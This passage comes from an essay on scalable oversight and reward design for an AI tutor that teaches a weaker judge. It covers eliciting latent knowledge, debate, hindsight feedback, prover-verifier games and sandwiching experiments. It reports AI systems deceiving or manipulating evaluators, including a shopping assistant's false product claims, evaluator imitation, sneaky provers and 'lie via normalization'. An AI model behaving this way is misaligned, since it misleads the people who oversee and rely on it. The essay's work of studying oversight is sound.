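An approval reward trains the tutor to persuade on every topic, while a held-out reward leaves its habits on untested topics roughly as they were. A held-out reward doesn't train an honest tutor to be less honest about an untested topic such as cancer, but it also doesn't train a tutor that tends to bluff to stop. Similarly, Macina and colleagues' tutor kept giving away solutions because nothing penalised it.

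"Roughly" is needed because untested topics can still affect the score indirectly. Careful caveats about cancer take time away from teaching about livers, so training might remove the caveats. A false but gripping story about a cancer scandal might also make the judge pay closer attention to the liver chemistry, which would earn the falsehood a little reward. I expect both effects to be much weaker than the effect of directly rewarding persuasion, but nobody has measured them.

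### Why a perfect answer key is not enough

The general problem is called eliciting latent knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show if somebody carries out a plan. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model has the information that somebody tampered with the cameras, and the problem is how to train it to report this.

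Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a fact latent for people who can't observe it directly. In one of their examples, a drone sends its laser measurements to a human operator who sees every data point but can't interpret any of them. The drug judge similarly sees the full structure of the molecule on the screen but doesn't know what the ring means. Teaching the judge would make some of these facts easier to check. Friedl and colleagues accept that better tools can make latent facts observable, but they doubt that this will ever cover everything people want to ask about.

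Suppose a model learns to label code as correct or faulty from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. Two policies would get full marks. One reports whether the code is correct, and the other reports what the engineer would say. They differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, and the training data contains no such code. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the training method does not favor one equally successful policy over another, it may produce the one that imitates the evaluator.

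The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, because every fully capable model then imitates the evaluator, which gets more reward than honesty. Suppose the laboratory's liver cells lack an enzyme that makes certain compounds toxic inside the body. The lesson with the highest held-out reward would teach the judge to predict the laboratory's results, including the wrong ones.

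The theorem shows only that training with a perfect answer key may go wrong, not how often. *Notes on Learning the Prior* relays Christiano's pessimistic argument that giving answers that look good to people may be the simpler policy, since it involves only information that people can check. But imitating a person requires a model of that person as well as of the subject. I don't think anyone can settle this without experiments.

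#### Truth and honesty in training

One line of experiments is fairly encouraging. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

The original work, *Spilling the Beans* (2025), includes a follow-up relevant to answer keys. The researchers collected very hard questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time, which they took to mean that it believed that answer. Training it to call the answer wrong, which was true but contrary to its belief, removed most of its honesty on other topics. Training it to stand by the wrong answer instead restored much of that honesty.

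An answer key rewards a tutor for teaching what is true, but a mistaken tutor can honestly teach something false. If the key lists a ring as toxic and the tutor's best guess is that it's harmless, the held-out reward favours a lesson the tutor doesn't believe. That lesson helps the judge, but the tutor may also be learning to teach whatever the examiners want, which is a bad habit in a field with no examiners. This is a guess, because the experiment trained models to comment on their own answers, not to teach.

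### Learned priors and the husky on the snow

Imitative generalisation, Barnes's simplified version of Christiano's idea of learning the prior, has people do the generalising instead of the model. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* gives an example about dog breeds. Developers have a labelled set of photos in which every husky happens to stand on snow, and an unlabelled set in which some huskies stand on grass. The people available to label photos know dogs but don't know the breeds.

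A model trained on the labelled photos could learn to call any picture with a lot of white in the bottom half a husky. This rule makes no mistakes on the labelled photos but fails on photos taken on grass. A person would find the rule absurd, and the scheme is meant to use that reaction.

It does this by searching for a text Z, a set of instructions for labelling photos, that maximises

log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

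P(Z) is the probability a person gives to Z before seeing any labelled photos. P(y | x, Z) is their probability for the known label y of photo x, assuming Z is true. The sum runs over all the labelled photos. *Notes on Learning the Prior* derives the formula from Bayes' theorem, by which the probability of Z after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of each known label given Z. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. So the best Z is the one a person would find most probable after studying every photo, even if there are billions.

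People can't rate billions of photos and texts, so models learn to predict both probabilities from a sample of human ratings. Once the search has found the best Z, people use it to label a random sample of the second set, and another model learns from those labels how to label the remaining photos. No model has to generalise from snow to grass, because people have already done so using Z.

The sum over photos is a performance reward, similar to a held-out reward, because it rises when the text helps a person reach the known answers. The prior term, log P(Z), is a form of approval because it rises when the person finds the text believable.

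Suppose there are 100 labelled photos, and each of three texts leads the person to assign a probability of 0.95 to the right label for every photo.

| Text | Prior probability | Prior term | Performance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| A husky is any dog with white pixels below it | 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | −5.1 | −18.9 |
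| Huskies live only where snow lies all year, and a similar dog on grass is a malamute | 1 in 20 | −3.0 | −5.1 | −8.1 |

The prior term rules out the white pixels, which performance alone could not do. It would also rule out a text that listed every photo's label. If the person gave each of those 100 claims a 50% chance of being true, the prior term would be −69.

If the third text, which is false, came with a fluent history of the breed that made it five times as believable as the true one, it would win. A single labelled husky on grass would reverse that result. Readers of the false text would give that label a probability of perhaps 0.05, so the false text's total would fall to −11.1, against −9.8 for the true text.

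Known answers therefore outweigh believability on the points they cover, but believability alone decides the questions nobody can check, so the tutor is again rewarded for approval there. This is still better than rewarding approval for everything, provided the person's prior beliefs are good. Barnes's labellers have seen dogs all their lives and know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on the ground it stands on. The drug judge has no such experience of rings and would have little reason to doubt a plausible falsehood about them.

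### Can anyone judge a text that long?

A text that contained everything a model has learned about dogs would be enormous. Barnes asks what written instructions a blind person would need to label photos. These instructions would have to explain how to find edges pixel by pixel. Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. A person could then reject notes that describe a "snow detector" setting off the "husky detector" without any evidence of ears or fur. Christiano first pictured Z as much bigger than a neural network, but later concluded that it would have to reflect the network's own structure.

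In notes published as *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), Geoffrey Irving explains that it is hard to give any long text a probability because a person has to know how every sentence depends on the others. Suppose four sentences each say, in slightly different words, that a husky is a big, fluffy dog like a wolf, and each has a probability of 0.9. They are true or false together, so the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9. Adding the unrelated sentence "Tomatoes are usually red", also at 0.9, lowers the probability to about 0.8. Someone who treated the four paraphrases as independent would get 0.66 for them, and would think a hundred paraphrases almost impossible.

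A deceptive system can exploit this. Irving describes choosing statements that seem independent but aren't, which makes the whole set look less likely than it is. He also describes "lie via normalization", in which a system makes whichever part is under discussion look probable, although the parts can't all be probable at once. For example, a tutor could give each of ten rival explanations of a toxic reaction a 30% chance, each in a separate lesson. No single lesson would look wrong, but the chances would add up to 300%.

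Another researcher, Rohin Shah, suggested having two AI systems debate the text, repeatedly halving it until they disagree about one sentence. But the person still has to judge that sentence in light of the rest of the text. Irving had thought about what such a debate would look like but didn't know, and took this as some evidence that it may not exist.

Irving also saw a possible benefit in a single probability for the whole text. In an example borrowed from the economist Tyler Cowen, government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds readily to demand, and a higher minimum wage only if it doesn't. A system that answers the two questions separately could assume whatever suits each answer, but if it covers both in one text, it has to make the same assumption for both.

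Bowkis and colleagues trace a current problem in AI safety research to the same difficulty. Ten papers that all suggest a model is safe are much weaker evidence if they share an assumption that nobody has noticed. One proposal is to have an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative results. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these results alone, and the first would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. This resembles a held-out reward for teaching, and the condensed research would be short enough for people to check.

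#### A small working relative

Something like a search for Z already exists on a small scale. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* describes a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's standing instructions and keeps the versions that earn the most reward. Whatever the system learns has to appear in those instructions, so if it learns to cheat, they contain directions for cheating, usually in plain English. According to MATS, the research programme that hosted the work, deleting those directions made the model better behaved and kept its legitimate gains.

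Here the reward selects the text, and a person then edits it using their own prior. A tutor's lessons are also readable, so they are easier to inspect than a network's weights. But a reader can delete only what they recognise as wrong, and would probably leave in the false history of the husky.

### The case from science

The best reason for optimism is that scientists have repeatedly reached truths nobody could check beforehand by building on results they could check. By the 1820s, astronomers knew that Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and in the 1840s two of them calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. As Friedl and colleagues recount, Johann Galle found Neptune in September 1846, about one degree from the calculated position.

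A lesson that improves predictions across many different tests probably contains something that is true beyond those tests. Suppose a tutor in 1840 had been rewarded for teaching people to predict the motions of the known planets. The law of gravity would have been an excellent lesson because it is short and works for all of them, and students could also have used it to find Neptune, which had not yet been discovered.

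Soon afterwards the same reasoning failed. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers inferred another unseen planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Einstein showed in 1915 that Mercury strayed because Newton's law is slightly wrong close to the Sun. Everyone involved was honest, and Newton's theory had passed nearly every test anyone could give it.

Science recovered from its mistake about Vulcan because people kept looking. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science progresses despite poor individual judgement because later results expose earlier mistakes. This correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. They think it could fail for AI safety, because developers who wrongly conclude that a system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake. The drug judge's mistakes about cancer would likewise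 come to light only after patients had taken the drug.

Scientists also don't work only for results that somebody will check. Many share even findings that bring them no reward, because they care about the problem. A held-out reward gives the tutor a reason to share what it has learned, which a reward for its own correct answers would not. But it can't replace good faith on untested topics.

### What happens when models train on easy questions

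Experiments on whether training carries over from easy questions to hard ones have given conflicting results. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reported one of the most detailed experiments in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the results of more than 4,000 language models to estimate the difficulty of each question in six collections of test questions. They then divided each collection into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

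Training on one group of questions helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was large, some models did worse than before training. On a collection of academic questions, training on the easiest tenth helped with the next-easiest groups, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. The pattern was much the same for all seven models, which ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters.

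Earlier studies had more encouraging results. Kordi and colleagues cite one by Hase and colleagues (2024), in which models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues suspect that such results come from using human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, which match poorly with what is hard for models. The strongest correlation they found was 0.56, between difficulty for models and answer length on a set of mathematics problems, and most were far lower.

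Human difficulty seems more relevant to oversight, though. Developers want to go from questions people can check to questions people can't, and the second group may be easy for the model. The optimistic studies are therefore closer to the question about tutors than Kordi and colleagues' criticism implies. Kordi and colleagues also trained their models only to imitate correct answers, without reinforcement learning.

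How well training carries over seems to depend on both the training method and how the new problems differ from the old ones. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), researchers trained models on small planning problems and tested them on bigger ones. Every method except the simplest form of fine-tuning helped, and reinforcement learning helped most. But when the researchers presented the same kind of problem in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative. Likewise, a judge who has learned about toxic rings from structural diagrams might get little help from that training when the evidence is a table of blood tests.

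Transfer between subjects is uneven too. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models trained on one of four subjects with checkable answers and tested on the other three. The researchers calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each of the twelve combinations, and this minimum was higher than the original model's in nine. Training on mathematics raised the minimum in every other subject, by as much as 25.9 points. Training on database queries lowered the minimum in mathematics by 4 points.

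#### From checkable answers to open-ended conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come closer to testing whether success carries over from checkable to uncheckable questions. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. They rewarded one copy for correct answers to mathematics problems and another for open-ended conversations, scored by a reward model fitted to human preferences.

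| Training | Mathematics | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, rewarded for right answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Conversation, rewarded by the reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved scores on the two conversation tests 45% and 71% as much as training on conversation did. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many subjects, scored about the same as the mathematics-trained model (30.3% and 65.0%).

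These figures probably understate how much useful improvement carried over. Another language model marked both conversation tests by choosing the answer it preferred, so some of the missing improvement may be skill at pleasing a judge, which would be no loss. However, the gap remained on Arena-Hard after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting.

In the mathematics column, training with the reward model improved the model's mathematics almost as much as checking the answers did, even though the reward model was never given the correct answers. This weakens the case against rewarding approval. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have absorbed some knowledge of what correct reasoning looks like. The training was also short, and Kenton and colleagues' model improved at first too, before it learned to impersonate its judge.

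All these experiments measured what a model could do after training. With a tutor, the judge also has to apply the lesson to questions nobody can check, and none of the experiments included a judge who learned anything.

### An experiment that hides the answers

Developers can study the problem directly in a field where answers exist by keeping them hidden until the end. Ajeya Cotra proposed this approach in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the full version. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model without any help from experts, including anything the experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts assess how well they did. The non-experts can then change their method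 and try again, until they have one that works the first time.

Bowman and colleagues' own trial, which Recchia and colleagues later re-examined, was simpler. Ten people, five on each of two tasks, answered 100 questions per task with a chatbot's help, and the researchers marked their answers against existing answer keys. They scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The researchers didn't train the model during the trial or withhold part of the field, so the trial doesn't show whether good oversight carries over to questions nobody can check.

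For the drug tutor, an experiment could run as follows:

1. Experts prepare questions about liver damage and heart damage, and lock away all the heart answers.
2. Developers train the tutor with a held-out reward on the liver questions alone.
3. New judges take the tutor's lessons on both organs.
4. The judges assess the tutor's verdicts on new compounds, half of them right and half wrong.
5. The experts unlock the heart answers and mark everything.

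Other judges would take lessons from the same tutor before any training, and from a version trained on both organs. The developers could then calculate, for the heart questions,

share carried over = (L − U) / (B − U)

where L is the judges' accuracy after lessons from the tutor trained on livers, U is their accuracy after lessons from the untrained tutor, and B is their accuracy after lessons from the tutor trained on both. If U is 62%, L is 68% and B is 74%, half the benefit carried over. A further group should learn from a tutor trained on approval for both organs. If persuasion harms judges, this group could score below U.

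The results would also help distinguish the three failures. If the judges do well on liver compounds from the original laboratory and badly on those from another, they have probably learned a shortcut. If the tutor teaches falsehoods about hearts but answers correctly when asked directly, it is selectively honest. If its heart lessons are true and the judges still don't improve, the knowledge didn't extend far enough, or the judges couldn't use it.

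In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposed a similar test in 2021 for models that answer questions about French. People would train the model on grammar and definitions, then test it on tone, with bilingual experts marking the answers only at the end. Christiano recommends using three to five categories, because developers will face only a few big jumps from questions they can check to questions they can't. The drug experiment could use four or five organs and withhold each in turn.

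Christiano guessed that training on the first two categories would not be enough. Training the model to give plausible answers about tone as well might work better. If someone asks whether an author is angry or sad, a person who speaks no French can still reject a reply that only translates a word. The model would then have to answer truthfully or make up a convincing answer, and the truth might be easier to learn because the model already answers other questions truthfully. Even then, Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

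Plausibility is another form of approval. Rewarding it removes nonsense, as the prior term does in the husky example, but it may also favour a convincing false lesson over a true one that is badly explained. Developers should therefore run the drug experiment both with and without a reward for plausible heart lessons.

The tutor may already have read the hidden answers. Language models train on a good deal of text about cardiology, in which honest explanations are common. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research that scientists completed after the model's training data ends. Christiano suggests using a game-playing system that has never read anything about the game, which would be much like asking AlphaZero to explain its own moves.

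Somebody has the answers in every version of the experiment, so it can't include a question that nobody can answer. Developers could measure how quickly the benefit falls as the hidden topic gets further from the tested ones, as Kordi and colleagues did for increasing difficulty, but they would still have to extrapolate to slow cancers.

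## Which other rewards could keep a tutor honest?

A held-out reward can't cover questions without an answer key, and it takes a lot of resources even where a key exists. Several other rewards might fill some of those gaps. Most still rely on somebody's approval but change who gives it, or what that person has seen before giving it.

### Let someone else grade the lesson

Developers could have someone other than the learner set the reward. The drug judge would take the lesson, and a second person would read the transcript and score it. The tutor would then gain nothing by tailoring the lesson to a judge who is tired or trusts a good anecdote.

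This removes the danger that a tutor will learn to manipulate its judges to win their approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that models trained on simulated user feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings, developed manipulative strategies to get good ratings, and that standard evaluations may not detect these strategies.

An outside grader has weaknesses too. Kenton and colleagues' model learned to fool a judge that took no lessons and never changed during training. Separating the grader from the student stops the tutor from creating new errors in its grader, but the tutor can still exploit the errors the grader already makes.

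Graders may not need to be very good at first. Suppose they give an honest lesson 7 out of 10, and a smoother, misleading lesson 9 if they miss the problem and zero if they notice it. The misleading lesson earns less on average once graders notice the problem more than 22% of the time. Chemists could probably do that. But training would then favour lessons that mislead in ways chemists don't notice, so developers would have to keep checking the graders, for instance by giving them lessons with planted mistakes.

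The grader also can't measure how much the judge understood. A lesson can be entirely correct and still confuse the judge, and that confusion would have been useful feedback.

If no human expert exists, developers could teach two groups of judges with two different tutors and have each group grade the other group's tutor. A tutor would then gain nothing by making its own pupils gullible. But two tutors built from the same base model would probably share many mistakes, and each group would approve the mistakes its own tutor had taught it. The idea is untested, and it depends on how different the tutors are.

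### Wait until the judge has seen the consequences

People often rate advice before they know whether it was good. *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), proposes showing them the outcome first. A model simulates the outcome so that people don't have to wait for it.

The main experiment uses a shopping assistant. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution and can choose among three. The assistant can see each television's features, but the customer can't. In ordinary training, an evaluator rates the assistant right after the conversation. In hindsight training, the evaluator gives feedback only after a language model has simulated the customer's purchase and revealed whether the television meets the requirement. A language model also plays the customers and evaluators.

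Liang and colleagues scored each customer's result from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while the customers' results got worse. One assistant trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

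The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained assistants. Buyers learned afterwards whether the product met their requirement, and they could return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
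| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who used the first assistant did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, yet the two assistants' ratings right after the conversation were almost the same.

The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. Claiming that a television has 8K resolution may persuade the customer to buy it, but it doesn't change what the customer finds after opening the box. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulator makes mistakes, since the assistant can't increase its reward by causing them.

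For the drug tutor, simulation would avoid the long wait for liver damage to appear in patients, and so have the same effect as raising q, the chance that the judge discovers a wrongly accepted verdict, in the earlier model of penalties. But the shop had a table of product features to supply the outcomes, whereas a simulator of compound 14 would have to model correctly whether the ring is toxic. If the simulator and the tutor both wrongly treat the ring as harmless, the simulator will show the judge healthy patients, and the judge will approve the lesson with even more confidence. Hindsight therefore discourages the tutor from distorting what it knows, but does not correct errors it shares with the simulator.

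Judges can also be limited to seeing the outcomes of what they accept. People in the shopping study who bought nothing received no further information. A drug judge who rejects a safe compound would never see the patients the compound could have helped, so a tutor could avoid blame by making the judge afraid of every compound. Developers would have to simulate the outcomes of rejected compounds as well.

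Some evidence suggests that the better habits carried over to other tasks. After hindsight training on shopping alone, a model's average score on tests of how well it avoids hallucination (making things up) rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while immediate feedback left it at 0.43. That is encouraging for topics the reward doesn't cover, although these tests also have known answers.

### Set a second tutor against the first

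In debate, whatever reward one system loses goes to the other, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In teaching, one tutor could give the lesson on liver toxicity and another could look for what the lesson got wrong or left out. The judge's approval would still set the reward, but the judge would first hear the best objection the second tutor could find.

#### Debate compared with a single adviser

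The studies from 2024 mostly showed that debate helps a judge who doesn't have access to a text. More recent experiments have tested judges who lack knowledge or hold mistaken beliefs, which is closer to the drug judge's position.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true before and after three rounds of conversation with GPT-4o. In some sessions two copies of the model argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

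| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

When people started with the right answer and the single adviser argued against it, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. People also reported more realistic confidence after debates. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15 points for people with mainstream views and under 5 for sceptics, and the advantage for sceptics could easily be chance. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges.

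This comparison favors debate because the adviser argued for the wrong side about half the time, whereas a tutor would normally teach what it believes is true. As Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out, it isn't surprising that people did better when they heard both sides than when they heard only one, which was often false. But the improvement from 63% to 70% doesn't depend on the comparison with the adviser.

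*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar result on less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser made no clear difference. The researchers selected about half of the judges for holding a false general belief about the topic, which explains the low starting accuracy.

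This experiment is especially relevant to teaching because, after some debates, the researchers asked people about a related point that the debate hadn't covered. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy on these questions was 51% before the debate and 58% after, but the statistical test gave no evidence of a real improvement. The researchers say the benefit transferred, which seems too generous. Debate helped people answer the question being debated, but nobody has shown that it taught them much about related questions.

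#### What the judge does with an objection

In 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* made a fairer comparison between a single adviser and a debate, using programming and logic problems. The single adviser chose its own answer and defended it. In the debate, a critic built from the same model decided for itself whether the answer was right and argued for that view. A weaker model then judged.

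The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, the judges' scores rose by 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The gain in one pair shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected about as many right answers as before. The other two pairs showed no clear change.

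Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe two examples in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that suggest why. In one, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The program rejected an input only if s was smaller than n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic then suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible sum is 5, and the judge worked through the case and rejected the program. The judge only had to check one small claim rather than solve the whole problem.

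In the other example, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when n = 0. The judge wrongly replied that the code had a special rule for that case and accepted the program.

Debate seems to help only when the critic is better than the judge at recognising mistakes and the judge checks what the critic says. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges who reached the right verdict had nearly always done some checking themselves. In one of the other two pairs, the share who had done so fell from 82% with the single adviser to 31% with a critic. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

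A second drug tutor would easily meet the first condition, since it knows more chemistry than the judge. The second condition is harder to meet, because the judge could check an objection such as "the lesson ignored six failed drugs with this ring" by looking up the drugs, but couldn't check one that takes years of experience to appreciate. Teaching and debate might therefore help each other, because a good lesson would let the judge check more objections.

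These experiments used untrained debaters, and training could teach both sides new tricks. Kenton and colleagues' results with a length-limited critic suggest that debate still works reasonably well. With a weaker judge, another round of rebuttal restored some of the lost protection. Debate also doesn't correct mistakes that both tutors share. If both believe the ring is harmless, neither has a sincere reason to object.

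### Reward explanations that a weaker checker can verify

One good reason for a tutor to be convincing is that its reasoning is easy to check, and prover-verifier games try to train for this. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems and a much smaller one, the verifier, to predict which solutions were right. The prover alternated between a helpful role, in which it earned the most for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky role, in which it earned the most for wrong solutions that did. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on a mixture of solutions that included the latest sneaky solutions.

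The prover was at first rewarded only for right answers. Its solutions grew longer, combined several ways of solving the problem and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Like Wen and colleagues' reading model, this prover had no incentive to explain its answers well.

After several rounds of the game, the helpful prover got more solutions right than the untrained model, and people could judge its solutions just as well. These people took no part in the training, so learning to write for a small model also led the prover to write solutions that suited human readers. This is better evidence than most studies with simulated judges can provide. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to find, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had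 design flaws.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the original game lowered the prover's accuracy to 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on right answers. To fix this, they divide the work between two models. One learns to solve problems, and the other, the translator, learns to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer.

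| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained with the game | 22.3% |

The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy. Its solutions became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check. They also acknowledge that the single prover may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof.

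The translator is a little like a tutor because it has to present a stronger model's conclusion to a weaker reader. It must keep that conclusion even when it's wrong, so the scheme relies on the verifier to reject well-presented mistakes. Neither study tested anyone later without help, so a reader might follow every solution perfectly and still be unable to judge the next one alone.

A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to read. A verifier that stands in for the drug judge therefore has to be weaker than the tutor but still able to follow a chemical argument.

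Both schemes need problems with known answers to train the verifier, and reasons that can be put into words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can hardly explain. The medicinal chemist's worry about a ring may be just as hard to explain. If so, a tutor rewarded for checkable explanations might leave out the knowledge the judge needs most.

The sneaky prover might also be useful for testing the drug judge. The test needs wrong verdicts that look plausible, and a model trained to write them could supply harder ones than a tutor produces by accident.

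#### What if the reward is only for convincing the verifier?

Kirchner and colleagues also tried removing correctness from the prover's reward, leaving only the verifier's approval. In each round, they let the prover fool the verifier until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right, then repaired the verifier by adding the prover's solutions to its training data. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool. But people judging the prover's solutions showed no significant improvement, though this test had design flaws too.

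Repairing the judge this way might keep an approval reward useful for longer. But labeling the solutions that fooled the verifier still requires an answer key, and a human judge can't start over each round as the verifier did.

### Pay nothing unless the facts are right

Developers could keep the approval reward but withhold it whenever the tutor gets something wrong. Macina and colleagues' gates work this way, but they withhold a reward for the student's improvement instead of one for approval. The effect depends on what the tutor has to get right.

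Requiring every statement in the lesson to be true removes the incentive to invent evidence, which was the Old Bailey prosecutor's main fault. But a tutor could still mislead the judge with a selection of true statements, as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example did. Lesson B, with its fluent account of successful drugs, might contain no false sentences.

Alternatively, the tutor could earn a point only when the judge accepts a verdict that is right. In the acceptance model, this reward is pt. With a tutor that is right 70% of the time, lesson A earns 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63 and lesson B earns 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. Lesson B, the misleading one, still earns slightly more because it leads the judge to accept almost every verdict, including the right ones.

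The tutor has to lose something when the judge accepts a wrong verdict. With a penalty of c points,

reward = pt − c(1 − p)f

Lesson A earns 0.63 − 0.03c and lesson B earns 0.665 − 0.24c, so lesson A earns more once c exceeds one sixth. A small penalty is enough here if developers apply it to every wrong acceptance. If they catch only some wrong acceptances, the penalty has to be larger, as in the earlier penalty model.

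Gates can also disrupt training. Kirchner and colleagues tried a strict gate that gave the helpful prover a fixed low score for any wrong answer and the verifier's score otherwise. This worked less well than a softer rule that put more weight on convincing the verifier. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning much about correctness. They may also not have found the best settings for the strict gate.

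Developers have no good way to set the gate for topics where nobody can check the facts. If unchecked statements pass, the tutor is back to an ordinary approval reward, and if they fail, the tutor learns to avoid those topics.

### Does the reward favour telling the truth?

These rewards look very different, so developers need a common way to test them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose the agent score difference, which measures how much more an AI system earns by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. In its simplest form it is

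agent score difference = log p_true − log p_false

p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after hearing a system argue for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after hearing a system argue for that one. The two come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to one. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29.

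The measure exposes the judge who believes everything, since both probabilities are then one and the difference is zero.

For their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on Brier scores, which simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false). Apart from the factor of two, this is the same kind of quantity as t − f in the acceptance model. They tested several procedures on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models arguing.

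| Procedure | Agent score difference (at most 2) |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge's own opinion, with no argument | 1.24 |
| One argument from one side | 1.23 |
| Single adviser whom the judge can question | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The second row represents a system rewarded for agreeing with what the judge already thought. That works fairly well here because the judge could solve most of the problems, but it would be useless with a judge who knows nothing. In the last row, letting the judge ask questions made it much easier for a lying adviser to win. That is a concern for tutoring, which usually involves conversation. However, this was a small trial with one fairly weak judge, and people might use their questions better.

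The COVID-19 study allows a rough version of the calculation with people. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that people ended up agreeing with the single adviser 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% of the time when it didn't, a difference of 21 points. In the debates, the true side won 70% of the time and the false side 30%, a difference of 40 points. Before any conversation, people were right about 62% of the time, so a system rewarded for agreeing with their initial views would have had a difference of about 25 points. Debate therefore rewarded honesty more than agreeing with those initial views would have, but the single adviser setup did not.

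#### Comparing an honest lesson with a misleading one

The same test works for lessons. Developers would have one tutor teach a topic as truthfully as it can and another mislead judges about it. They would then give the lessons to similar groups of judges and calculate the reward each tutor would have received. A reward that scores the misleading tutor higher is unsafe to train on, even if the average lesson looks good.

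In the acceptance model, an approval reward fails the test because it scores lesson B higher, while a held-out reward passes. A reward that counts only accepted right verdicts fails narrowly, but it passes if half a point is subtracted for each wrong verdict accepted.

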